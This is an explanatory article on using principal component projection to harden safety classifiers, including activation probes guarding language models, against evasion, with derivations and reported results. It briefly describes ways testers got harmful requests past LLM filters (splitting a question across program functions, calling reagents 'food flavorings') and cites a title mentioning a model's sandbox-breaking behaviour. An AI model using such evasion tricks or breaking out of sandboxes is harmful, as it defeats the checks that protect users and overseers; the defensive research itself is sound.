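# Principal component projection as a defence for safety classifiers against adversarial evasion

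## Safety classifiers, evasion attacks and principal components

Principal component projection simplifies data before a classifier processes them. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method more than a century old, to find the directions in which the data vary most, then keeps those directions and drops the rest. Since the mid-2010s, security researchers have studied this as a defence against people trying to fool classifiers.

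Suppose a company runs a filter to catch harmful inputs, such as malicious files or requests for help with a cyberattack. An attacker takes an input that the filter catches and alters it until it gets through but is still harmful. The company notices that there are many directions in which ordinary inputs hardly vary, suspects that the attacker is using those directions, and considers discarding them. It needs to know how much harder this would make the filter to fool, and how many more ordinary inputs the filter would get wrong.

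### What safety classifiers do

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether an input or output is harmful, so that software or a person can block, flag or review it. Older kinds include spam filters, malware scanners and network intrusion detectors. Some classifiers work on images. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a model card for one that detects images of child sexual abuse. Much recent work concerns filters that guard large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

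One way to build such a filter is to prompt another language model to judge the conversation. This works well but is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a judge as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost. A developer can also train a smaller language model for the job, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did at the AI company Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their "exchange classifier" reads each reply together with the prompt that produced it.

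An activation probe needs far less computation. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies the activation vector x by a vector of learned weights w, adds a constant b, and flags the text if the score wᵀx + b exceeds a threshold. Because the language model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no extra work. Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues work, runs such probes in its public Gemini models. Developers also use the two kinds of classifier in sequence. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier for a final decision.

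A newer technique lets the guarded model judge its own conversation just after it replies. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged, was 1%.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of partners could use. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5, and a weaker model may answer the requests they block. The classifiers were tuned cautiously at launch and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

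Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The successor model, Fable 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, yet Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anyone who proposes a defence for a safety classifier has to report both how many attacks it stops and how many harmless inputs it misclassifies.

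### Evasion attacks and the size of a change

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. The altered input x′ is called an adversarial example, and its difference from the original input x, δ = x′ − x, is called the perturbation. Corrupting the classifier's training data is a different attack, called poisoning.

Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, and two norms dominate the literature:

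- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of values in the input.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|.

The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the sizes of two changes differently. Researchers have tested many attacks and defences on MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels and is stored as 784 numbers, here ranging from 0 for black to 1 for white. Adding 0.1 to every pixel gives a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a perturbation with a norm of 1 on both measures. The first change is therefore smaller by L-infinity but larger by L2, so a claim that a classifier resists "small" perturbations means little unless the norm is specified.

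Finding the perturbation is easiest when the classifier is linear, as the simplest probes are. The boundary between "harmful" and "harmless" is then the flat surface where wᵀx + b = 0. The shortest way across it runs parallel to w, and the distance is |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖₂. For a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a tiny change to the input raises the classifier's error fastest, and steps that way. Stronger attacks take many small steps. The one that Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used against ten detection schemes searches for the x′ that minimises

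‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′),

where ℓ is a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards the answer the attacker wants, and the constant c sets how much that matters against keeping the change small.

Norms suit images better than they suit language. Someone attacking a chatbot's filter can rewrite the whole prompt, as long as the model still gives the harmful answer. Some testers recruited by Cunningham and colleagues split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to piece it together. Others had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". These are evasion attacks too, though the perturbation is hardly small. A probe receives a vector of numbers, so norms and directions apply to it, but an outside attacker can change that vector only by changing the text.

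### What the attacker knows

The same defence can look excellent or useless depending on how much its attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels:

- A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the defence and builds adversarial examples against the undefended classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of defence is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
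- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the defence and all its parameters. The more common name is a white-box attacker.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat, so the limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers can both mount one. The limited-knowledge attacker lacks the target model's parameters but can still succeed, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools another trained separately for the same task. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker therefore trains a substitute model on similar data, attacks the substitute with full access to it, and tries the resulting inputs on the real target.

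Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), who proposed PCA as a defence in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, classify attackers slightly differently. They also consider a white-box attacker. Their two weaker attackers are both unaware of the defence, and differ in whether they know the original classifier's design. Both would count as zero-knowledge in Carlini and Wagner's scheme.

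For a commercial language model, the middle level is probably the realistic one. Users cannot inspect the classifier's parameters, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published papers on how they build their probes. The white-box test is still worth running, because a defence that survives it does not depend on secrecy.

### Principal component analysis

PCA starts from n ordinary inputs, each a column of d numbers (784 for MNIST). The calculation has four steps.

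1. Centre the data. Compute the average input and subtract it from every input, so that the collection has its middle at zero. Arrange the results side by side in a matrix X with d rows and n columns.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = XXᵀ. Each entry on its diagonal measures how much one feature varies, and each entry off the diagonal measures how far two features rise and fall together. (Many textbooks also divide by n. That rescales all the variances alike and leaves the directions as they were.)
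3. Factor the matrix as C = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal components: perpendicular directions, each of length 1. The matrix Λ has the variances along those directions on its diagonal, in descending order λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, and zeros elsewhere.
4. Choose a number k and keep the first k columns of U. Call this smaller matrix U_k. The space that its columns span is the retained subspace.

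Now take a new input x, after subtracting the same average. The product U_kᵀx gives its k coordinates within the retained subspace. Multiplying by U_k again puts the result back into the original d-dimensional space, which gives the projection U_kU_kᵀx, the closest point to x that the retained subspace contains. The length of whatever is left over is the reconstruction error:

r(x) = ‖x − U_kU_kᵀx‖₂.

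The four points (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) illustrate this in two dimensions. Their average is already zero, and they are stretched along the diagonal from lower left to upper right. The covariance matrix has 10 in both diagonal entries and 8 in the other two. Factoring it gives a first component along that diagonal, with variance 18, and a second component at right angles to it, with variance 2. Keeping only the first component (k = 1) projects every point at right angles onto the diagonal. The point (2, 1) lands on (1.5, 1.5), and its reconstruction error is the distance between the two, about 0.71. The other three points have the same error.

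Suppose an attacker starts with an input at (2, 2), which lies exactly on the diagonal, and moves it to (3, 1). The perturbation is (1, −1), with an L2 norm of about 1.41. Projection moves (3, 1) back to (2, 2), which removes the perturbation. The change can also be detected from the reconstruction error, which at about 1.41 is twice that of any ordinary point. If the attacker instead moves the input the same distance along the diagonal, from (2, 2) to (1, 1), projection leaves the change untouched and the reconstruction error is zero.

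The defender chooses how many components to keep. The usual guide is retained variance, the share of the total variance that the first k components account for: (λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d). In the example it is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Variance is often spread far less evenly in real data. Bhagoji and colleagues found that 331 of the 784 components keep 99% of the variance in the MNIST training images, so the other 453 account for the remaining 1%. This is because neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke tend to be light or dark together, and the pixels near the border are almost always black.

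### Projecting inputs and rejecting them

A defender can use this calculation in two ways. The projection defence classifies only the part of an input that lies in the retained subspace. In Bhagoji and colleagues' version, the defender computes U_k from the training data, projects the training set, trains a new classifier on the result, and then projects every incoming input before classifying it. The defender hopes that an attacker who can no longer use the low-variance directions will need a larger perturbation. The classifier can take either the k coordinates U_kᵀx, which are compact, or the full-length projection U_kU_kᵀx. For an image, the full-length projection is still an image, though slightly blurred, so it suits networks that depend on the arrangement of pixels.

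The defender can instead leave the classifier alone and put a check in front of it. The check computes the error r(x) and rejects the input, or sends it for review, if r(x) exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender can measure r(x) on a large sample of harmless inputs and pick the value that only 1% of them exceed. This fixes the false positive rate at about 1% as long as the traffic stays similar. The projection defence has no threshold for setting the false positive rate. It lowers clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with, and the defender has to measure that after retraining.

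Both defences share a limitation of PCA, which uses only the inputs and not their labels as harmful or harmless. Low variance in a direction means only that ordinary data are nearly constant along it, and that direction may still strongly affect the classifier's output.

If the two points below the diagonal in the four-point example, (2, 1) and (−1, −2), are harmful and the two above it are harmless, the diagonal separates the classes perfectly. After projection, the harmful (2, 1) and the harmless (1, 2) both sit at (1.5, 1.5), and the other two points both sit at (−1.5, −1.5). The projection keeps 90% of the variance, but no classifier can do better than chance on the projected points.

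## Why discarding low-variance directions should stop an attack

The four-point example shows that projection can ruin a classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues nonetheless expected it to hurt attackers far more than it hurts accuracy. Their reasoning comes down to three premises:

1. The information that a classifier needs lies mostly in high-variance directions.
2. Cheap perturbations, meaning those with a small norm, lie mostly in low-variance directions.
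3. Removing the low-variance directions therefore leaves an attacker with only expensive perturbations.

The defence assumes that low-variance directions carry little of the information the classifier needs, and that the small perturbations that evade the classifier lie mostly in those directions. If the first assumption is false, the defence greatly reduces accuracy, and if the second is false, it gives little protection. Even if both are true, an attack can still succeed, because some of these perturbations may lie in the directions that the defender keeps.

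### Why cheap attacks use low-variance directions

For a linear classifier, the link between low variance and cheap attacks follows from a short derivation. Describe each input by its principal components, so that z = Uᵀx holds its coordinates and v = Uᵀw holds the classifier's weights on them. This only rotates the axes, so all lengths stay the same, and the score becomes

v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v_dz_d + b.

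Here λᵢ is the variance per input, so √λᵢ is the standard deviation of zᵢ. As ordinary inputs vary, the term vᵢzᵢ typically moves the score by about |vᵢ|√λᵢ. For components to influence the score equally, |vᵢ| must be proportional to 1/√λᵢ, so a component with a hundredth of the standard deviation needs a hundred times the weight.

Large weights help the attacker. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the score falls on the correct side of zero. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary runs parallel to the weight vector w and has length m/‖w‖₂, so it moves the input furthest along the components with the largest weights. Among components with equal influence, the ones with the lowest variance have the largest weights.

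Bhagoji and colleagues concede that real components are not all equally useful to a classifier. They compared each component's variance with its weight in a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to find a wide margin while keeping its weights small. On MNIST, many components with very low variance had large weights, and the weights tended to shrink as the variance grew. The first component was an exception. It had the largest weight because it points roughly from the average of one class to the average of the other. When they retrained the classifier on projected data, the relationship between variance and weight mostly disappeared.

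A defender has to impose the projection because ordinary training optimises only for accuracy on the training data. The first step of a support vector machine or a neural network is already a linear map, so training could find the projection on its own. But if a large weight on a low-variance component corrects a few mistakes, training will keep that weight, however much it helps an attacker.

### An example with two components

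Suppose that inputs have two principal components, z₁ and z₂, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The classifier computes the score 0.1·z₁ + 10·z₂ and labels an input "harmful" if the score is positive. Each term typically moves the score by about 1, so the two components have equal influence.

A harmful input at (10, 0.1) has a margin of 2, with each term contributing 1. The weight vector has length √(0.1² + 10²) ≈ 10, so the input is 2/10 = 0.2 from the boundary. The smallest attack that brings the score to zero moves the input to about (9.998, −0.1), almost entirely along z₂.

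Now the defender drops z₂, which held only 0.01% of the variance. The score is 0.1·z₁, the margin falls to 1, and the length of the weight vector falls to 0.1. The distance to the boundary is now 1/0.1 = 10, fifty times what it was. An attacker who does not know about the change and submits (9.998, −0.1) lowers the score from 1 to 0.9998, which is almost no effect. (An attacker who does know would push along z₁ instead.)

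The classifier has lost one of its two pieces of evidence, so it will misclassify some ordinary inputs that it used to get right. The defence is still worthwhile in this example because the margin only halved while the weight vector became a hundred times shorter.

### From a distance to a guarantee

The same formula gives a guarantee for any linear classifier that works on projected inputs. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, call it a robustness certificate. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the retained components, and let u hold the weights that the classifier puts on them, so that the score is uᵀWx + b. A perturbation δ changes the score by uᵀWδ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of that change is at most ‖Wᵀu‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂. So no perturbation with an L2 norm below

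m(x) / ‖Wᵀu‖₂

can change the classifier's answer, where m(x) is the margin at x. In the two-component example, Wᵀu is (0.1, 0) and the margin is 1, so the certified radius is 10. This holds even against a white-box attacker. With more than two classes, the defender repeats the calculation for each rival class and takes the smallest radius.

If the attacker's limit is on the L-infinity norm, the denominator becomes ‖Wᵀu‖₁, the sum of the absolute values. That sum is smaller when the weights are concentrated on few pixels, which is why Steunou and colleagues prefer sparse PCA, a variant in which each component uses only a few of the original features. A component of length 1 spread evenly over all 784 MNIST pixels has absolute values that sum to 28. If it uses only 39 pixels (about 5%, the share Steunou and colleagues keep), the sum is at most about 6.2. For a classifier that uses only this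 component, the certified radius is then at least about 4.5 times as large at the same margin.

The certificate does not establish how large the margin will be. If projection shrinks the margin as much as it shrinks the weights, the defender gains nothing. The certificate is also exact only for linear classifiers. For a neural network, Steunou and colleagues bound the sensitivity by multiplying two numbers: the most that the network's output can change per unit of change in its input, and the most that W can stretch a vector. For ordinary PCA, the second number is 1 whether the defender keeps 10 components or 500, so any improvement in the bound has to come from the network that the defender trains after the projection.

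### A softer version

Dropping a component also discards any useful information it carries. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore also propose "anti-whitening", which keeps low-variance components but makes them harder to use. Whitening is a standard step that rescales the components so that they all have the same variance. Anti-whitening widens the differences in variance by multiplying each coordinate zᵢ by λᵢ^(c/2), where the defender chooses c > 0.

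With c = 1, the standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 in the example become 100 and 0.01. The classifier can still use the smaller component, but only with an enormous weight, and training discourages those. A support vector machine normally adds a penalty of ½(v₁² + v₂² + …) to its training error. After anti-whitening, the penalty in terms of the original coordinates is

½(v₁²/λ₁ᶜ + v₂²/λ₂ᶜ + …).

In the example, λ₁ is 100 and λ₂ is 0.01, so the penalty for the same weight is 10,000 times as large on z₂ as on z₁. Ordinary regularisation raises the penalty on every component by the same factor. Projection leaves the penalty on the retained components unchanged and makes the penalty on the others infinite.

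### Whether variance measures relevance

The claim that the useful information lies in high-variance directions has much weaker support. Defenders often point out how few components hold most of the variance, but PCA ignores the labels, so this shows only how well a few components can reconstruct the images. For example, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, report that 90% of the variance is held by 86 of the 784 components in MNIST and by 98 of the 3,072 in CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

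The claim about information is also in tension with the claim that an attack needs only small changes to the input. If low-variance components held no useful information, a well-trained linear classifier would give them no weight, and an attacker would gain nothing by changing them. The derivation above works because those components are useful.

Both claims can still be roughly true in a simple model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) analyses two classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose the class averages are +μᵢ and −μᵢ along component i, the standard deviation within each class is σᵢ, and the components vary independently. The best classifier gives component i a weight proportional to μᵢ/σᵢ². The component's usefulness depends on μᵢ²/σᵢ², which compares the gap between the classes with the spread within them. Its contribution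 to the squared length of the weight vector is proportional to μᵢ²/σᵢ⁴. Dividing this contribution by the usefulness gives 1/σᵢ², the classifier's added vulnerability per unit of useful information.

A component with a standard deviation of 0.1 can be just as informative as one with a standard deviation of 10, but using it makes the classifier 10,000 times as vulnerable. Discarding it is worthwhile if the other components suffice, but the classifier will lose some accuracy, and the defender can't predict how much from variance alone.

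Ilyas and colleagues also ran an experiment showing how much information fragile features can hold. They picked a random new class for each CIFAR-10 photograph, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier assign the photograph to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, they chose the new class by a fixed rule, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the classifier still got 43.7% right.

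The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about the classes. Removing every fragile feature would discard that information, but PCA would not necessarily do so. Ilyas and colleagues count any function of the input as a feature, however complicated, and rescale all features to the same variance. Fragile features and low-variance components overlap in the Gaussian model, but nobody has shown that they are the same in photographs.

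Another of their experiments showed that filtering the data can make a network robust when the filter removes the right features. They first trained a network with adversarial training, in which a developer generates attacks during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. They then built a set of images that kept mainly the features this network used, and trained a new network on it in the ordinary way. The new network did well on both ordinary and attacked images. However, they needed an already robust network to find which features to keep, whereas PCA chooses what to keep by variance alone.

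For a safety classifier, the more serious problem is that signs of harm can be rare, and rare features have low variance. Suppose a feature equals 1 when an input contains some sign of harm and 0 otherwise. If a share p of inputs contain the sign, the feature's variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a sign found in half of all inputs, but about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller, for a sign found in 1 input in 10,000. PCA would rank the rarer sign near the bottom even if it identified harmful inputs perfectly. If the defender computed the components from harmless inputs only, the feature's variance could be zero.

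The defender can reduce this problem by computing the components from a sample in which half the inputs are harmful, but this only helps with the kinds of harm in the sample. PCA may also drop a feature merely because of its units, since recording it in metres rather than centimetres divides its variance by 10,000.

### Neural networks and unused directions

Bhagoji and colleagues offer only an intuition that their argument carries over to neural networks, which are not linear. Other researchers have since found a different reason to expect weaknesses in low-variance directions, which applies whether or not those directions are useful.

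If a direction has no variance in ordinary data, a classifier can put any weight on it without changing its answer on any ordinary input. In the example, let z₂ always be zero in ordinary data and start with the score 0.1·z₁. An input at (10, 0) is then at distance 10 from the boundary. Adding 10·z₂ to the score changes nothing for ordinary inputs but cuts this distance to about 0.1. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this tilting the boundary. They show that when the data have low-variance directions, every linear boundary has a tilted counterpart that performs as well or almost as well and is arbitrarily easy to attack.

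Such a boundary could exist without training finding it, but Melamed and colleagues prove that training does find one in a simple kind of network. The network has one hidden layer of m neurons, each of which outputs max(0, wᵢᵀx), where x is the input and wᵢ is a weight vector adjusted during training. All the training data lie exactly in a subspace of the d-dimensional input space, leaving ℓ dimensions unused.

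Each step of training changes wᵢ by a combination of training inputs. Those inputs all lie in the subspace, so the change does too. The part of wᵢ orthogonal to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial values. These values have no effect on ordinary inputs, which have no component in those directions, but an attacker can add such a component to an input.

The resulting weakness is large. With high probability, the network's output changes outside the subspace at a rate of at least

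√(kℓ / 2md)

per unit of distance, where k is the number of neurons active on the input. If half the neurons are active and 90% of the dimensions are unused, that is about 0.47. The inputs in this analysis have a length of around √d, while training stops pushing the output up once it reaches a much smaller size. A perturbation that is tiny compared with the input can therefore be enough to change the answer. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a single direction works for every input in the subspace, with only the distance varying.

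Their proof that an attack exists holds only when there are many more unused dimensions than neurons. For 784-pixel images, this condition allows only about three neurons, so the proof does not cover any practical network. They regard this as a limitation of the proof technique, and their experiments with deeper networks show the same pattern.

If real data behaved like this, projection would be an excellent defence. It would remove the leftover random weights completely without changing clean accuracy, because ordinary inputs already lie in the subspace. But the defender would hardly need it, because Melamed and colleagues show that starting training from smaller random weights also removes most of the weakness. L2 regularisation does too, because it shrinks all the weights a little at each step, including those that the data do not affect.

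The smaller starting weights were tested on MNIST images projected onto 32 components, using three kinds of attack on 200 images. Attacks that had to leave the subspace and attacks with no restriction both needed larger perturbations than before. Attacks that had to stay inside the subspace were almost as easy as before.

Real data lie between the two theories. Some low-variance directions hold useful information, as in the linear derivation, so removing them lowers accuracy. Others hold noise left over from the start of training, and removing them does not affect accuracy, but a direction's variance does not indicate which kind it is.

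*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network is approximately linear close to any input. Under this approximation, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction is (m/‖w‖₂²)w, where m is the correct class's lead in score over its nearest rival and w is the difference between the gradients of their scores. For each input, this perturbation lies in a subspace with no more dimensions than there are classes, which for CIFAR-10 means at most 10 dimensions out of 3,072. But the subspace comes from the network's gradients and can change from one input to the next. The derivation does not connect it to the components that PCA would drop, so it does not show that PCA would remove the perturbation.

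### Attacks that stay close to real data

PCA can describe only flat subspaces, but real inputs probably lie near a curved surface, which researchers call the data manifold. For example, rotating a handwritten 7 by a few degrees gives another plausible 7, but the average of the two images is a blur.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They generated letters from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and distortions, so that they knew the manifold exactly. For each adversarial example they found the closest point on the manifold, which was almost always the original image, so the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same on a dataset of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold using each image's 50 nearest neighbours.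 This supports the claim that small adversarial perturbations point away from the manifold, at least for attacks with no restriction on direction.

Stutz and colleagues then searched for adversarial examples on the manifold itself and found some, though these were much harder to find. They look like meaningful edits, such as an 8 that has lost its tail, whereas ordinary adversarial examples look like random noise. Stutz and colleagues argue that they are plausible inputs that the classifier gets wrong, like any other mistake. More training data made them rarer but barely affected the success of unrestricted attacks. No projection can remove such examples without also removing real inputs.

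There is plenty of room between the manifold and the retained subspace as well. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate how many dimensions the images of a single CIFAR-10 class really occupy. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²),

which equals d if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one of them is above zero. For the four points in the earlier example it is 20²/(18² + 2²), or about 1.2. For the photographs in one CIFAR-10 class it is about 10, and a second measure, which allows for curvature, gives about 20. A defender who wants 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10 has to keep 216 components. An attacker can move a long way from anything resembling a real photograph and still remain inside that subspace.

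### Whether robust networks favour the top components

If weight on low-variance components causes the vulnerability, then networks that resist attack should put less weight there. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjecture that adversarial training works by undoing the tilt along low-variance directions. The Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues behaves this way. Adversarial training makes its classifier act as though every component had at least a certain minimum variance, which limits the weights on the smallest components, an effect that resembles anti-whitening.

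The evidence from real networks is less clear. Salvatore and colleagues studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from completely fragile to highly robust. For each class, they started from images of random noise and changed them until the network was at least 90% confident that they belonged to the class. They then used the participation ratio to measure how many dimensions these images occupied. It was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust networks, still far above the roughly 10 for real photographs.

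The method accounts for part of the figure for standard networks. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, so the images are still almost pure noise, which fills every dimension. The robust networks are more informative because their images had to change much more, but the main directions in which those images varied matched the principal components of real photographs only slightly better than chance. Robust networks do narrow down what they accept, but apparently not to the subspace PCA would pick.

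*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) reports results still less favourable to PCA. It uses a type of network whose internal switches each correspond to a flat boundary in the input space, so the weights can be compared directly with the principal components. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the weights of adversarially trained networks matched the top components less closely than those of ordinary networks did. Building a PCA layer into the adversarially trained networks lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

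Their explanation for this does not work, because it treats different hyperplanes as the same one. They say that PCA minimises the distance between the data and a hyperplane, while adversarial training increases it. But PCA places the retained subspace close to the data, while adversarial training moves the network's decision boundaries away from the data, and a network can do both.

The choice of norm may be a better explanation. The argument for PCA uses the L2 norm, which stays the same when the axes rotate from pixels to principal components. Both teams studied networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The certificate shows that resistance to these attacks depends on the sum of the absolute weights on the pixels, which changes when the axes rotate. Keeping that sum small favours using few pixels, while principal components of images usually spread over many. The two studies therefore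 do not refute the argument for L2 attacks, but they suggest that it does not automatically apply to other limits on the attacker.

### Whether only expensive attacks remain

Even in the linear case, how large a change the remaining attacks need depends on how many components the defender discards. Suppose the two-component example has a third component with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, so that it has as much influence as each of the others. Suppose also that an input lies one standard deviation out along each component, on the harmful side.

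| Components kept (by standard deviation) | Margin | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 1 and 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 10 and 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10 only | 1 | 10 |

The distance an attacker must move an input to evade the classifier depends mostly on the least variable component that the defender keeps. If the defender discards that component, the next least variable one becomes the easiest to attack. Discarding more components increases the distance further but also removes some of the evidence the classifier uses.

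Concentrating a classifier on a few directions can also create new weaknesses. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares an ordinary network with one whose weight matrices act mainly along a few strong directions. Across 100 inputs, attacks on the ordinary network spread over all 20 directions examined, while attacks on the concentrated network focused on a few to which it was highly sensitive. These are directions in the network's weights, not principal components of the data, so the result only suggests that projection might create a similar weakness. A defender should check how strongly the retrained classifier responds to each remaining component.

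Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, make a broader objection. They found directions along which an image network's class scores change in much the same way for many different images. The network is vulnerable along these directions, which also largely determine the class it chooses. Restricting the network to fewer directions can make it look more robust, but a well-designed attack still works along the directions it still uses.

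Whether projection makes an attack harder depends on how one measures the change to the input. In the two-component example, the attack on the original classifier moves z₂ by 0.2, which is two standard deviations. After projection, the attacker has to move z₁ by 10, which is one standard deviation. The change is now fifty times larger in L2 distance but half as large relative to the normal variation in the inputs. Ilyas and colleagues trace vulnerability in their Gaussian model to this mismatch between L2 distance and the natural spread of the data. They show that, for a fixed total variance, vulnerability is smallest when every direction varies equally, in which case PCA would have no low-variance directions to discard.

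A large change along a direction in which ordinary prompts already differ widely may have no drawback for someone rewriting a prompt to get past a filter.

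## What projection gains in robustness and costs in accuracy

In 2017, Bhagoji and colleagues tested their defence on MNIST and on smartphone motion-sensor data from 30 people walking, using stairs, sitting, standing or lying down. For the smartphone data, the classifier had to name the activity from 561 measurements derived from the sensor readings. Bhagoji and colleagues used a linear support vector machine on both datasets. On MNIST they also used small fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The main network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

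Researchers trained each classifier with and without projection, then measured how often an attack of a given size turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The white-box figures are exact for the linear model, but a better attack on a neural network might succeed more often than the one tested.

| Classifier and data | Components kept | Attack | L2 size | Success without projection | Success with projection |
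|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, MNIST | 80 | Unaware of the defence | 0.5 | 99% | 2% |
| Linear, MNIST | 80 | White-box | 0.5 | 99% | 19.75% |
| Network, MNIST | 40 | White-box, one step | 1.0 | 41.4% | 16.7% |
| Network, MNIST | 40 | White-box, optimised | 1.0 | about 65% | 29.5% |
| Network, MNIST | 40 | White-box, optimised | 1.5 | about 90% | 63.8% |
| Linear, activities | 70 | White-box | 0.5 | 77.3% | 48.3% |

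Much of the protection for the linear model depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence. A white-box attacker succeeded ten times as often as an unaware one, though still far less often than against the undefended model. To fool the defended model on half the test images, the white-box attacker needed perturbations of size 0.95, about six times the 0.16 needed without the defence.

Projection makes the linear model more robust, but the undefended linear model was very easy to fool. The undefended network was only a little easier to fool than the projected linear model, since the optimised attack needed a size of 1.0 to succeed on about 65% of images. The network was also far more accurate on clean images (97.47% against 90.64%). A defender with a linear model could have got most of the same robustness, and much better accuracy, by switching to a small network instead of using projection.

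Projection helped the network less, raising the size the optimised attack needed for 90% success from 1.5 to 2.16, an increase of 44%. It also cut the success of L-infinity attacks of size 0.05 from 41.6% to 10.1%. Bhagoji and colleagues tested transferred attacks too, by building adversarial examples of L2 size 1.5 on the main network and trying them on a larger one. Projection reduced the success of these attacks from 51.2% to 13.2%.

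Anti-whitening, a softer version of projection that shrinks low-variance components instead of dropping them, did slightly better overall. With c = 2, the one-step attack succeeded 17.1% of the time at size 1.0, about the same as with projection onto 40 components. At size 1.5, it succeeded 34.4% of the time, compared with 39.2% for projection. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.76 for projection.

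In their discussion of limitations, Bhagoji and colleagues report that projection made a convolutional network with 98.91% accuracy on MNIST only marginally more secure. This is the paper's most important result for image classifiers, because convolutional networks were already the standard choice for images. Such networks detect small local patterns across an image, and the researchers suspect that PCA destroys some of the local information they rely on. Carlini and Wagner soon found that an undefended convolutional network resisted attack better than any of the projected networks they tested.

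### Choosing how many components to keep

The number of components k sets the exchange rate between robustness and accuracy. These are the clean accuracies that Bhagoji and colleagues measured on MNIST:

| Components kept | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 91.52% | 97.47% |
| 331 | 91.37% | 97.35% |
| 100 | 90.89% | 97.36% |
| 80 | 90.64% | 97.25% |
| 60 | 90.47% | 97.38% |
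| 40 | 89.03% | 96.71% |

Removing the first 704 components, which leaves k = 80, lowers the linear model's accuracy by 0.88 percentage points. The paper also gives this loss as 0.22% in a summary table and about 1.2% in the text, but neither figure matches the measured accuracies. Going from k = 60 to k = 40 removes only 20 components but lowers accuracy by another 1.44 points.

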